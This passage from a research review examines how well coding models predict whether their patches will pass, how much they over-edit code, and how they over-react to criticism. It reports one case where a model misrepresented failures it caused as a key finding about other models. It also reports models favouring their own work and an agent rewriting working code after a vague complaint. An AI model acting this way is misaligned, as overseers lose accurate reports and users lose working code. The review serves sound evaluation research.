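Reasoning models did no better than the others, and sometimes did worse. This contrasts with Yoon's results on trivia, where long reasoning improved both calibration and discrimination. This may be because every agent here worked in many steps and saw the results, so even the non-reasoning models had some chance to notice mistakes.

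Kaddour and colleagues found the opposite trend in average confidence. They had a separate run of the model read the first 25%, 50% or 75% of an agent's steps and estimate the agent's chance of success.

| Steps seen | GPT-5.2-Codex: estimate | AUROC | Gemini 3 Pro: estimate | AUROC | Claude Opus 4.5: estimate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 67% | 0.53 | 87% | 0.49 | 58% | 0.62 |
| 50% | 63% | 0.51 | 80% | 0.64 | 37% | 0.52 |
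| 75% | 47% | 0.53 | 67% | 0.64 | 17% | 0.52 |

Confidence fell on 97% of the tasks for Opus 4.5 and 71% for GPT-5.2-Codex. By the last checkpoint, Opus 4.5 was underconfident by ten points. Kaddour and colleagues call this "cold feet" and consider it uninformative, because confidence fell about equally whether the patch would pass or fail. For Opus 4.5, the drop was slightly larger on eventual successes (46 points) than on failures (38). Stopping the agent whenever confidence dropped sharply would therefore have discarded good work at least as often as bad. Gemini fits this description less well because its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64, but with 22 successes that rise could be noise.

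The two studies probably differ because of who was judging. In Barkan's experiment, the model rated its own progress in the conversation where it was doing the work. Kaddour's estimates came from a fresh run that read a partial transcript and was told to look for signs of confusion. A half-finished job may look like a failing one. This explanation is a guess, because the benchmarks and models also differed. In both studies, average confidence changed a lot during the work, but the estimates did not get much better at predicting which patches would pass.

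### Asking for bugs instead of approval

A reviewer who sets out to confirm that a patch works will usually find reasons to think it does. Kaddour and colleagues therefore tried a different prompt, which instructed the model reviewing the patch to look for edge cases, failure modes and gaps before giving its estimate.

One task came from Open Library, an online book catalog whose search results lacked an identifier. The patch added the identifier to the list of fields that the program fetches from its search engine. The ordinary reviewer saw a one-line change that matched how the program handled similar identifiers, and gave it an 85% chance of success. The reviewer looking for bugs traced the data further and found that the function that assembles the results for the user would still leave the new field out. It gave the patch a 25% chance, and the patch failed.

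The prompt reduced ECE for all three models, from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2-Codex, from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini 3 Pro. The share of failing patches with an estimate of 70% or higher fell from 72% to 45%. The cost per review rose from \$0.23 to \$0.52 because the reviewer took nearly twice as many steps.

The Open Library review is impressive, but the lower ECE could have a simpler cause. When most patches fail and most estimates are high, subtracting the same amount from every estimate improves calibration, even if the reviewer has found no new bugs. To separate the two effects, Kaddour and colleagues compared how far the estimates dropped on passing and failing patches. A reviewer that only became more pessimistic would lower both equally and leave its AUROC unchanged, while one that found real bugs would lower its estimates more on failing patches.

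| | Drop on passing patches | Drop on failing patches | p-value of the difference | AUROC, ordinary review | AUROC, bug search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 11 points | 12 points | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 points | 18 points | 0.18 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 points | 16 points | 0.09 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

For GPT-5.2-Codex, the prompt only lowered the estimates. Rescaling the model's ordinary estimates, without a second review, brought ECE down to 0.01. For Gemini and Claude, the estimates fell more for failing patches than for passing ones, as we would expect if the search found real faults. Kaddour and colleagues conclude that the prompt adds information for these two models. They may well be right, but differences this large could arise by chance in a sample of 100 tasks.

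The estimates made partway through the work show that a good ECE can mean little here. GPT-5.2-Codex at the 75% checkpoint and Opus 4.5 at the halfway point both had an ECE of 0.19, better than in the bug search, but their AUROCs were only 0.53 and 0.52. The models had become well calibrated, by the standards of this study, mainly by lowering their confidence estimates across all tasks.

Combining estimates showed the same trade-off. For both GPT-5.2-Codex and Opus 4.5, taking the higher of the in-advance and after-the-fact estimates gave the best AUROC of any combination or single review (0.68 and 0.65) and the worst ECE (0.44 and 0.46). Taking the lower estimate improved ECE to 0.32 and 0.31 but reduced AUROC to 0.57 and 0.54. The higher estimate is therefore more useful for choosing which patches to check, while the lower gives a more realistic success rate.

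Asking a different model for a second opinion was of limited help, because the models often made the same wrong prediction. In advance, all three models predicted the same outcome on 87 of the 100 tasks, nearly always success, and only 13% of these shared predictions were right. With the bug-finding prompt, they agreed on 44 tasks and were right on 38% of those. Correct shared predictions therefore rose from about 11 to about 17, but the main benefit of the prompt was that wrong ones fell from about 76 to about 27.

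### When the model reviews its own patch

In Kaddour's study, each model reviewed its own work, which could have biased the reviews in its favor. To test this, Kaddour and colleagues swapped some patches between models on 25 tasks. GPT-5.2-Codex seemed to favor its own patches, giving them an average of 74% and Gemini's 51%. Gemini seemed to favor GPT's patches, giving them 91% and its own 72%.

Both models, however, gave higher estimates to GPT's patches, which had a pass rate 13 points higher on the full set of tasks. Quality may therefore explain part of each difference, though the test is too small to determine how much. Self-preference isn't needed to explain the overconfidence, because Gemini was most optimistic about patches it hadn't written.

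A model may also judge the same patch differently depending on where it appears in the conversation. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested this on SWE-bench problems that a weaker model had failed to solve. A model wrote a patch in a single attempt and rated its correctness on a ten-point scale. In the baseline condition, the patch appeared in a user's message in a new conversation. In the other conditions, the model rated the patch either in the reply where it wrote the patch or in its next reply.

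The ratings' AUROC fell from 0.99 in the baseline condition to 0.89 when the model rated its patch in the same reply, and to 0.92 when it did so in the next one. Discrimination suffered because ratings rose more for incorrect patches than for correct ones. When one model rated another's patches, the AUROC stayed at 0.99 even if the conversation made the patch look like the rater's own work. The paper is inconsistent about whether the figures for a model's own patches belong to GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found a similar ownership bias in question answering, but this experiment gives direct evidence that the bias harms discrimination as well as calibration.

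Khullar and colleagues point out that a developer who tests a reviewing model on a fixed set of other people's patches would measure 0.99, but would get about 0.9 when the model reviews its own patches.

Even an AUROC of 0.89 is far above anything in Kaddour's study, where the reviewer also saw the patch in a fresh context. The SWE-bench Pro tasks are harder, and their failures may be subtler than those of patches written in one pass. The leading models that OpenAI examined could also reproduce some of the original SWE-bench fixes from memory, and recognizing a known fix is much easier than evaluating a new one. The drop of 0.07 to 0.10 seems more likely than the AUROC of 0.99 to hold for new code.

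More recent models still seem to favor their own work. Epoch AI tests models on tasks from its own staff's jobs, such as planning experiments and designing charts, and grades the results as it would an employee's. Hong (November 2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six recent models met that standard, and that the models preferred their own output to better human work. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, which found that greater ability didn't reduce self-preference and could make it worse. Neither result is specifically about patches, and preferring the worse of two pieces of work is a different error from overestimating the probability that one of them is correct. Still, it would be unwise to assume that the problem disappears as models improve.

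### Confidence that code is secure

Vulnerable code can pass its tests and often does everything its users ask, so they may notice nothing until someone exploits it. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (Siddiq, Rahman and Santos, 2026) examined whether models can tell when their code is insecure. The study used two small, older models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and the newer open model Qwen3-Coder-Next.

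Each model wrote 12,000 short Python programs for 100 tasks that tend to produce a particular vulnerability. The model then stated its confidence that the program worked and, separately, that it was secure. A program counted as secure only if it passed its functional tests and withstood the researchers' exploits. By that standard, 12 to 15% of GPT-4o-mini's programs were secure, 16 to 17% of Gemini's and 5 to 7% of Qwen's, depending on how much randomness the researchers allowed in the output.

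All three models were overconfident about whether their code worked and whether it was secure, but more so about whether it worked. GPT-4o-mini's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.55 to 0.59 for function and 0.40 to 0.43 for security. Qwen's was about 0.77 for function and 0.25 for security. Token probabilities, which two of the models provided, were a very poor guide, with an ECE of about 0.80 for security. One other method had an ECE near zero, but it used the test results themselves, setting the confidence in each program to the share of that task's programs that passed.

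The way the researchers asked about security probably exaggerates the overconfidence. They told the model to assume that the code worked, but counted any program that didn't work as insecure. Suppose a program has a 30% chance of working and, if it works, an 80% chance of being secure. The right answer is 80%, but only 24% of such programs would count as secure, so an accurate model would look overconfident by 56 points. When Siddiq and colleagues looked only at programs that worked, calibration improved.

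They then tested the model on 125 tasks from real software projects in C, Java, PHP and Python. For each task, the model received a description of a known vulnerability and up to 50,000 tokens of the project's code, and wrote a patch. The table compares the results with those for the short programs. "False trust" is the share of all outputs that weren't secure even though the model's confidence was 80% or higher.

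| | ECE, short programs | ECE, real projects | False trust, short programs | False trust, real projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.411 | 0.697 | 16.9% | 83.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.161 | 0.721 | 9.6% | 70.1% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 0.241 | 0.734 | 9.0% | 73.9% |

(The paper also reports a second, higher set of ECEs for the short programs, of about 0.46, 0.25 and 0.41. The increase is large either way.)

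Siddiq and colleagues attribute the increase to the complexity of real projects, where the relevant code is spread over many files. But the task also changed from writing a new function to repairing a known flaw, and a patch that broke the build or failed an ordinary test counted as insecure. Asking a model to fix a vulnerability may also raise its confidence that the result is secure. Project complexity is therefore only one possible explanation, and the hard-easy effect would predict some increase whenever success becomes rarer.

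For a developer, the false-trust figures matter more than the cause. Accepting every security patch with a stated confidence of at least 80% would have let through most of the bad ones. On the short tasks, using low confidence to select programs for automatic repair fixed few vulnerabilities and often broke working code.

### What higher success rates change

Coding agents have improved a great deal since these experiments. The three models in Kaddour's study succeeded on 22 to 35% of the tasks in their sample, while Leodex's *Claude Fable 5 tops Epoch Index, dominates SWE-Bench Pro vs GPT-5.5* gives 2026 SWE-bench Pro success rates of 80.3% for Claude Fable 5 and 58.6% for GPT-5.5. Such a rise shrinks measured overconfidence even if no developer has worked on calibration, so reports of severe overconfidence on this benchmark may be out of date.

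A higher success rate doesn't by itself make the remaining failures easier to find. Imagine 100 patches, of which 80 pass, from a model whose confidence has an AUROC of 0.6, near the top of the range in Kaddour's study. A reviewer has time to read the 20 patches with the lowest confidence. If the confidence estimates for passing and failing patches follow bell curves of equal width, the reviewer will find only about six of the 20 failing patches, compared with about four if they picked 20 at random.

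The overconfidence could also return. Developers are likely to give better agents harder work, which lowers the success rate again. If the agents' confidence doesn't fall too, they will be as overconfident on the new tasks as earlier models were on the old ones. Barkan's and Kaddour's results give some reason to expect this, because confidence was only weakly related to the difficulty of individual tasks.

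Neither study covers Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, and the tests of self-attribution and security don't either. Epoch AI's work is much more recent, but it grades what models produce and doesn't compare stated probabilities with outcomes. It does include some telling mistakes by models. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment that GPT-6 Astra ran on other models. Astra set their token budget, the limit on how much text they could produce, so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do.

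That is a single case, and Epoch found that models generally did better on clearly defined work such as coding than on open-ended tasks. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, subtitled "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise", Owen and Bye (2026) gave agents the open-ended task of inventing a new training technique. The best attempts achieved 15% of the gain reported in a human-written paper.

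## Whether models change more code than they need to, and whether overconfidence is the cause

Someone who asks a model to fix a bug usually wants the rest of the code left alone. Each unnecessary change takes time to review and may break something. Studies disagree about how much models over-edit, mostly because they use different criteria for which changes are necessary. The main studies don't measure confidence, so they offer only indirect evidence on whether overconfidence is the cause.

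### Bugs with a known smallest repair

For most real bugs, nobody knows the smallest correct repair. In *When Models Edit Too Much*, published in September 2026, Tongyao Zhu, Wei Hern Lim and Min-Yen Kan avoided this problem by planting their own bugs in BigCodeBench solutions. Each solution, about ten lines long on average, got one or two small errors, such as an off-by-one list index. The smallest repair reverses those errors, and in half the tasks it changes a single token.

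They measured the size of an edit by its Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of tokens that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one text into another. They divided this by the length of the longer text. If $C$ is the function with the bug, $G$ the smallest repair and $M$ the model's repair, then

$$\text{excess} = d(M,C) - d(G,C)$$

If a function of 100 tokens has one wrong token, the smallest repair has a distance of 1/100, or 0.01. A model that corrects the token but also adds 50 tokens of safety checks produces a repair with a distance of 51/150, or 0.34, which exceeds the smallest repair by 0.33. Zhu and colleagues calculated this excess only for repairs that passed the tests.

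One bug needed a one-line correction to a boundary. GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and wrote 60 new ones, which validated the input, converted data types, masked missing values and resampled a curve. The one-line fix passed the same five tests. The researchers gave this function to 20 models five times each. Among the models that passed every time, each model's median number of new lines ranged from 2 to 60.

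That was an extreme case, but the average excess over 50 model settings was 0.195. The smallest repairs had an average distance of 0.017, so the passing repairs changed roughly twelve times as much as necessary. The table gives results for five models with reasoning on, first when asked only to fix the function and then when also asked to preserve the code.

| Model | Passed, plain request | Excess, plain request | Passed, asked to preserve | Excess, asked to preserve |
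|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.2% | 0.075 | 93.0% | 0.059 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.8% | 0.145 | 87.7% | 0.077 |
| GPT-5.5 | 82.3% | 0.299 | 83.3% | 0.159 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 76.3% | 0.265 | 77.0% | 0.218 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.3% | 0.395 | 81.0% | 0.226 |
| Average of all 50 settings | 81.5% | 0.195 | 83.7% | 0.131 |

In Zhu and colleagues' results for the 50 settings, models that failed more tests generally over-edited more, with a correlation of about −0.87 between pass rate and excess. They emphasize that a model can also pass many tests and still over-edit, as GPT-5.5 does.

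An annotator checked 100 passing repairs with a high excess and found unnecessary edits in 79. In 17 others the excess came from a valid alternative fix, and the remaining four were unclear. Some of the unnecessary edits could do harm. For example, one function was supposed to write measurements of processor use as separate lines. GPT-5.5 fixed the function's bugs but also made it write a single JSON array, which could break any program that reads the file line by line, and the tests didn't catch the change.

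### Asking and training for smaller edits

The plain request ended with "Fix and complete my function." The other version added "but keep as much of the original code as possible." The added clause reduced excess editing in all 50 settings and raised the pass rate in 40 of them, by 2.3 points on average, which suggests that at least some of the extra editing had been breaking code.

Stronger wording reduced the excess further in Qwen3-14B, the only model tested. Its excess was 0.123 with the plain request, 0.074 with the added clause, 0.035 when the prompt asked for the smallest possible patch, and 0.024 when it allowed only three changed lines. The pass rate stayed between 79% and 81%.

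Reasoning had mixed effects. With the plain request, it slightly reduced the excess in most of the models compared, but not in Claude Opus 4.7. It also made GPT-5.5's repairs more complex. With a prompt to preserve the code, reasoning made DeepSeek V3.2's edits larger. Larger models did not consistently make smaller edits either. In the Qwen2.5-Coder family, the excess rose from 0.108 at 14 billion parameters to 0.127 at 32 billion.

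Training worked better, but the results depended on the method. Zhu and colleagues first trained a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters to imitate the smallest repairs. It then fixed 93.2% of new programs with kinds of bug included in its training, but only 45.8% of those with other kinds. Its score on a general coding test also fell by 14.9 points.

Reinforcement learning avoided both problems. The model wrote 16 repairs for each program. A failing repair earned −0.2 points and a passing one earned 0.1 minus its excess, so a passing repair with an excess above 0.3 scored lower than a failing one. After this training, the model fixed 78.2% of the programs with unfamiliar kinds of bugs, its excess was 0.050, and its general coding score hardly changed. When the reward depended only on passing the tests, the model fixed 73.5% and its excess was 0.189.

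After training, the model also made smaller edits when fixing real bugs in Java, a language the training didn't include. It changed 35 tokens on average, down from 52. But it fixed only about 7% of those bugs both before and after training, so this is weak evidence of how a strong coding agent would respond.

### Removing each block and rerunning the tests

In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) of Microsoft examined 7,660 successful patches from 18 models running in GitHub's Copilot command-line agent. The models included Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Of the patches, 6,728 were for SWE-bench Verified and 932 were for DeepSWE, a set of 113 longer tasks in five programming languages.

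Nobody knew the smallest repair for these tasks, so the researchers split each patch into blocks of neighboring changed lines, undid one block at a time and reran the task's tests. If a test failed, the block was needed. They did the same with the developers' original patches.

On SWE-bench Verified, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developers did. Most of the difference came from new tests. Outside test files the ratio was 1.09, and for code alone it was 0.86. Of the edits that the task's tests didn't require, 61% were to tests, 21% to code, 13% to documentation, and the rest to comments or formatting. Reviewers may welcome the new tests, which caught 68% of the small bugs that the researchers deliberately added to the patched code.

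On average, 88.7% of the code blocks in an agent's patch were needed, compared with 86.4% in a developer's. Eleven of the 18 models left significantly less unneeded code than developers did, and three Gemini Flash models left significantly more. These averages understate the unneeded code in both groups, because a patch with only one code block automatically counts as 100% needed, and half the developers' patches had only one. Across all patches combined, about 26% of the agents' code blocks and 33% of the developers' were unneeded.

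On DeepSWE, by contrast, 58% of the extra edits were to code. Even so, the share of code blocks that were needed was about the same for agents (79.7%) and developers (78.5%).

### What counts as needed

The task's tests marked a third of the developers' own code as unneeded, so they can't be a complete guide to what a patch needs. Goel and colleagues therefore had GPT-6.1 Sol write short scripts to examine the blocks marked as unneeded. Each script ran the changed code with and without the block, and also ran the developer's version. Removing the block changed the program's behavior in 89% of the agents' cases, so a reviewer can't safely ignore this code.

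These scripts also allowed a stricter comparison that uses the developer's version to help determine which behavior was wanted. The table shows how the result depends on the rule.

| A code block counts as needed if removing it... | Agents | Developers |
|---|---|---|
| makes a task test fail | 88.7% | 86.4% |
| makes a test fail, or undoes behavior that the developer's patch also has | 92.5% | 97.0% |
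| makes a test fail, or changes behavior in any way | 97.8% | 97.0% |

Under the stricter rule, in the middle row, the agents go from 2.3 points ahead of the developers to 4.5 points behind. But this rule favors developers because it compares their patches with themselves. Any block in a developer's patch that affects behavior therefore counts as needed, even if it is superfluous, whereas an agent's block that affects behavior counts only if the developer made the same choice. The rule in the last row removes this advantage but is too lenient, because it counts every unrequested change as needed.

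The evidence therefore doesn't settle whether agents or developers write more unneeded code. It shows more clearly that agents make some changes nobody asked for. For 45% of the agents' code blocks that the scripts examined, the developer's version behaved like the agent's patch with the block removed. These blocks are about a tenth of all the code blocks the agents wrote.

### How both studies can be right

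Zhu and colleagues gave models short, almost correct functions, while the agents in Goel's study worked on whole repositories, where a real fix may require several changes. The two methods can also give different results for the same patch. Suppose GPT-5.4's 60 new lines formed one continuous block. The block-removal method would count all 60 lines as needed, because undoing the block would bring back the original bug and make a test fail. Levenshtein distance would count nearly all of them as excess.

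The block-removal method can also miss over-editing when an agent writes an unnecessary helper function in one place and calls it in another. Removing only the function breaks the program, so the function counts as needed. Conversely, when two blocks each prevent the same fault, removing either one alone changes nothing, so both look unneeded although the program needs one of them. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that removing blocks one at a time can mislead.

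The two results are compatible if models often write more code than necessary where they are making a fix, but don't add much more unneeded code elsewhere in the repository than developers do.

### Patch size and what maintainers accept

Luo, Keung and colleagues (2026), in *Refine After Generation*, compared patches from 28 systems on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard as of November 2025. Every system's successful patches were larger than the developers' patches, and the median system changed 122% more lines than the developers did.

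This is close to Goel's 2.33, but new tests can't explain most of the excess. The median system edited tests or test scripts in only seven of its successful patches, whereas 81.5% of the patches in Goel's study edited a test file. Trae made no such edits and still changed 98% more lines than developers did. These older systems may therefore have over-edited code more than the newer agents do.

However, Luo and colleagues averaged the percentage increases from each task, which may exaggerate the excess because a few small tasks with bloated fixes can dominate the average. If an agent writes five lines where a developer wrote one, and 100 lines where a developer wrote 100, its average increase is 200%, although it wrote only 4% more lines in total. In *WebCompass* (2026), which tested models on web code, the typical repair was close in size to the human one, but some were much larger.

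Luo and colleagues also found little difference between systems instructed to keep changes small, whose patches exceeded the developers' by 209%, and systems without that instruction, whose patches exceeded them by 191%. Zhu and colleagues' result, which this seems to contradict, is better evidence that asking for small changes works, at least for single functions, because they changed only the wording. The systems Luo compared differ in many other ways, and designers may have added the instruction because their systems wrote large patches. Goel and colleagues planned an experiment like Zhu's on whole repositories but did not run it.

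Another approach is to shorten the patch after the agent has finished. Luo and colleagues trained a model with 27 billion parameters to do this and applied it to patches from four systems. The average excess fell from 242% to 4%. Shortening broke 19 to 28 working patches per system and repaired 23 to 43 failing ones, so the net change in solved tasks ranged from −4 to +24 out of 500.

Goel and colleagues tried automatically removing every code block that could be deleted without making the agent's own tests or the project's existing tests fail. This removed about two-thirds of the unneeded blocks, but 11% of the patches stopped working.

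Large patches matter partly because people have to approve them. Whitfill and colleagues (2026) at METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, asked four open-source maintainers to review 296 AI-written patches. The patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The maintainers accepted only 68% of a sample of human patches that their projects had already merged. Even after adjusting for this, about half of the AI patches that passed the tests were not good enough to merge.

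The maintainers rejected patches for poor code quality, for breaking other code and for failing to solve the problem. Verbosity counted as poor quality, but METR doesn't report how often it led to a rejection. The agents also had no chance to revise their work after a review. The study is therefore better evidence that tests are too lenient than that models over-edit. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) found that unmerged agent-written changes tended to be larger and to touch more files than merged ones. That may be partly because bigger tasks are harder to get right.

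In METR's study, the acceptance rate without the adjustment was on average 35 points below the rate of passing tests. A model perfectly calibrated on passing tests would therefore still have been 35 points overconfident about whether maintainers would accept its work.

### How confidence could affect the size of an edit

Overconfidence could lead to over-editing if a model underestimates the risk of each extra change. Suppose an optional change brings a benefit $b$ if it works and a cost $c$ if it breaks something. If $p$ is the probability that it works, the change is worthwhile only if

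$$p\,b > (1-p)\,c, \quad\text{or}\quad p > \frac{c}{b+c}$$

When the harm from a bad change is four times the benefit of a good one, the probability $p$ that the change is safe has to be above 80% to justify making it. A model that estimates 95% when the true probability is 70% will make a change that it should have left out. Small errors in these estimates also compound over a large patch. If ten independent changes are each 95% safe, the chance that none of them breaks anything is about 60%. A model that estimates each is 99% safe will put that chance at about 90%.

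The higher pass rates in Zhu's experiment fit the overconfidence explanation, since models that edited less also broke less. But we would expect the same result from a model that added code by default, without estimating the risk at all.

Uncertainty could also make edits larger. A model that can't identify the faulty line might rewrite every line, and one that can't predict the inputs might add a check for every possibility. *Verbosity ≠ Veracity* (2024) found that four older models were more uncertain when they gave longer text answers to questions. If the same holds for code, a bloated patch may be a sign that the model is uncertain.

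### Other explanations for the excess

Zhu and colleagues suggest that models behave as if the user had asked for robust code rather than a small repair. Among the 530 passing repairs with the highest excess, 64% added broad checks or fallbacks, and 63% solved the task again in a different way instead of fixing the error. Training that rewards only passing tests could easily produce this habit, since it doesn't penalize extra code. The reinforcement learning results fit this explanation, because the excess stayed high until the reward accounted for the size of the edit.

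Evidence from agents also suggests that models write unneeded code out of habit. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) found that agents that begin by patching aggressively do so on both simple and complex tasks. In Goel's study, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash each solved about 81% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks, but Gemini left 3.6 times as much unneeded code per task. Across all 18 models, a model's share of needed code was unrelated to its success rate on that benchmark. The agents wrote 83% of the unneeded code as part of the fix itself, and little of it was left over from debugging.

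A model may also change too much because it treats the code it receives as unreliable. Errors in list slices and indexes led to some of the largest edits in Zhu's experiment, although models usually fixed them. The researchers think a model can treat such a small error as a sign of wider problems, and so treat the whole function as suspect. Mistaken complaints from users can have a similar effect. This overlaps with overconfidence, because the model may be too confident that the existing code is bad. Models also rate code more highly when it appears to be their own, which could make them more likely to replace someone else's.

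Finally, the request may be ambiguous. The prompt in Zhu's experiment described the function as what the user had written "so far" and asked the model to "complete" it, so adding features wasn't entirely unreasonable. Asking the model to preserve the code removed a third of the average excess, and the three-line limit removed about 80% of it in Qwen3-14B. Neither instruction contained any information about the bug or the model's reliability, so this is strong evidence that much of the excess depends on how the model interprets the task. But ambiguity can't fully explain the excess, because it ranged from 0.06 to 0.44 across models given the same plain request.

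Asking models to review their own edits gives mixed evidence about overconfidence. Goel and colleagues asked models to justify every part of a finished patch and drop whatever they couldn't justify. By the stricter rule, 66% of the code blocks they dropped were unneeded, but they dropped only 35% of all the unneeded blocks. If we treat each decision to keep or drop a block as a confidence rating, the AUROC is about 0.66. The models could have left out some of the unneeded code if asked, which is consistent with adding it out of habit. They kept the rest of the unneeded blocks, perhaps because they were too sure the code was necessary, or because they disagreed with the developer about what the fix should do.

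Habit and ambiguous requests have more direct support than overconfidence as explanations for unnecessary edits, mainly because researchers have made edits smaller by changing the reward and the wording of requests. Nobody seems to have tested whether changing a model's confidence also makes its edits smaller.

### An experiment to test the link

No study found for this report measured both confidence and edit size on the same repairs, so the link between them is still a hypothesis. Comparing models across studies doesn't help much. Gemini 3 Pro was the most overconfident model in the study by Kaddour and colleagues, and the Gemini Flash models left the most unneeded code in Goel's study. But in Zhu's experiment, Gemini 3.1 Pro over-edited much less than GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5.

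*Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* (2025) describes the closest existing method, which estimates the probability that a minimal patch would leave each token and line of a model-written program unchanged. Researchers could adapt this method to code that a model is about to edit, to test whether the model rates correct lines as likely to need changes.

Zhu's tasks would suit a direct test of whether overconfidence is the cause, because the smallest repair is already known. Before each repair, researchers could ask the model, in a separate conversation, how likely each existing line is to be correct and how likely the model's replacement would be to work. They could then check whether the model makes more unnecessary changes when it is more confident in its replacement. A correlation wouldn't prove that confidence causes larger edits, since some kinds of bug might affect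 both.

The researchers would therefore also need to change the model's confidence while keeping the task and the request the same. They could show it an accurate record of its past successes and failures, or steer the activations of an open model, as Kumaran and colleagues did with Gemma. Steering with a random pattern of the same strength would show whether any disturbance changes the length of the code. In half the runs, the researchers should also ask the model to preserve the original code, so that they can compare the effect of confidence with that of a clearer request.

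If overconfidence causes over-editing, lowering the model's confidence in its own code should make the edits smaller. If doubt is the cause, the edits should grow. If the main causes are habit and ambiguous requests, lowering confidence should change the edits little, while the request to preserve the code should still make them smaller. The test would have to leave the model's confidence in the existing code unchanged, because a model that trusted that code less might rewrite more of it.

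## Why models over-react when their work is criticised

The same model can be too sure of its work and too ready to give it up. It may give a patch a 90% chance of passing, then apologize and rewrite the code as soon as a user says that something looks wrong. If it really was that sure, one vague complaint shouldn't have been enough to make it rewrite the code. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, trace this apparent paradox to two opposing biases.

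### Sticking to an answer and giving it up

The researchers asked models which of two latitudes was right for a given city, and measured each model's confidence from its rescaled token probabilities. In a second turn, the model gave a final answer after receiving advice, supposedly from another language model with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%. The researchers had invented this adviser, so they could make it agree, disagree or give no answer. They also either showed the model its own first answer or replaced it with "xx".

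Their main model, Gemma 3 12B, answered 2,000 questions under every combination of these conditions. It changed its answer in 13.1% of cases when it could see its first answer and in 32.5% when it couldn't. The table also compares the model's final confidence in its first answer with the confidence given by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence.

| | First answer shown | First answer hidden |
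|---|---|---|
| Changed its mind, all cases | 13.1% | 32.5% |
| Changed its mind, adviser disagreed | 39.2% | 85.0% |
| Confidence compared with Bayes' rule, no advice | 21 points too high | about right |
| Confidence compared with Bayes' rule, adviser disagreed | 9 points too high | 30 points too low |

Seeing its own answer made the model 21 points more confident, although it had learned nothing new. Seeing a contrary opinion lowered its confidence far too much. When it saw both, the two errors largely canceled out. Whether a model tends to keep or change its answer therefore depends on which bias is stronger in that situation. GPT-4o, for instance, changed its answer in 83.8% of cases when the adviser disagreed, even when it could see its original answer.

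When asked to do the trivial task of picking the even number out of two, the model usually corrected a wrong answer that the researchers had substituted for its own, so it wasn't simply copying its earlier answer. Its tendency to keep the first answer also disappeared when the researchers attributed that answer to another model, which fits Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' finding that a model places extra trust in its own replies.

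### How far one opinion should move a model

Suppose a model is 80% sure of its answer to a two-option question, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees. If the model is right, the adviser disagrees only by being wrong, which has a 30% chance. If the model is wrong, the adviser disagrees by being right, which has a 70% chance. Bayes' rule then gives

$$P(\text{model right} \mid \text{adviser disagrees}) = \frac{0.8\times0.3}{0.8\times0.3+0.2\times0.7} = \frac{0.24}{0.38} \approx 0.63$$

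The model should become less sure but keep its answer.

When Gemma 3 12B could not see its first answer, opposing advice moved its confidence 2.58 times as far as Bayes' rule allows. In the example, confidence should fall about 17 points from 80%. A fall 2.58 times as large, about 43 points, would leave it at 37%, so the model would switch answers. Supporting advice had almost the right effect, with a ratio of 1.1. In the example, supporting advice should raise confidence from 80% to 90%, and the model would end up at about 91%.

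The ratio is an average over many questions and the example is only an illustration, but the model's actual choices were at least as extreme. When a 70%-accurate adviser disagreed and the first answer was hidden, the model switched more often than not unless its initial confidence was above about 96%. By Bayes' rule, a model that starts 96% sure should still be 91% sure after that disagreement. Even when the adviser was 50% accurate, and so no more informative than a coin flip, the model usually switched if its initial confidence was below 77%.

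The other models in the study are also old. The ratios for opposing and supporting advice were 3.40 and 1.26 in Gemma 3 27B, and 2.44 and 1.08 in GPT-4o. OpenAI's o1-preview also stuck to answers it could see, but the researchers couldn't get its token probabilities. A 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model ignored the advice altogether.

### Mistaken complaints about working code

A coding agent isn't told how accurate a user's complaints about code are, so it has to judge how much weight to give them. *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (Bui, 2026) tested how well five Gemini models do this. The results warrant some caution because Bui works at Google, which develops those models, and the complaints came from simulated users.

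A false reversal happens when a model breaks or abandons correct work because of mistaken criticism. The opposite error is a missed correction, where the model leaves a real fault in place after a valid complaint. In the simplest test, a model judged whether a finished patch met each of its requirements, received a complaint that named no failing case, and judged again. On the SWE-Together benchmark, the weakest model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, withdrew 28.4% of its correct approvals. The rate fell with each stronger model, to 8.9% for Gemini 4.0 Argon. On a second benchmark, SWE-Interact, the rates ranged from 6.6% to 14.7% and showed no such trend, so greater ability may not solve the problem.

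The complaints lowered the models' confidence by about the same amount whether or not the patch met the requirement, so they made the models more doubtful but no better at finding faults. Confidence can also fall midway through a task on good and bad patches alike.

In live coding sessions, models that over-react to criticism can break working code. One agent had written a class that keeps a user's cookies during a website login, and the code would have passed all 153 hidden tests. The user then said that the cookie handling didn't seem right and told the agent to redo it. The agent apologized and rewrote the file, which broke three tests.

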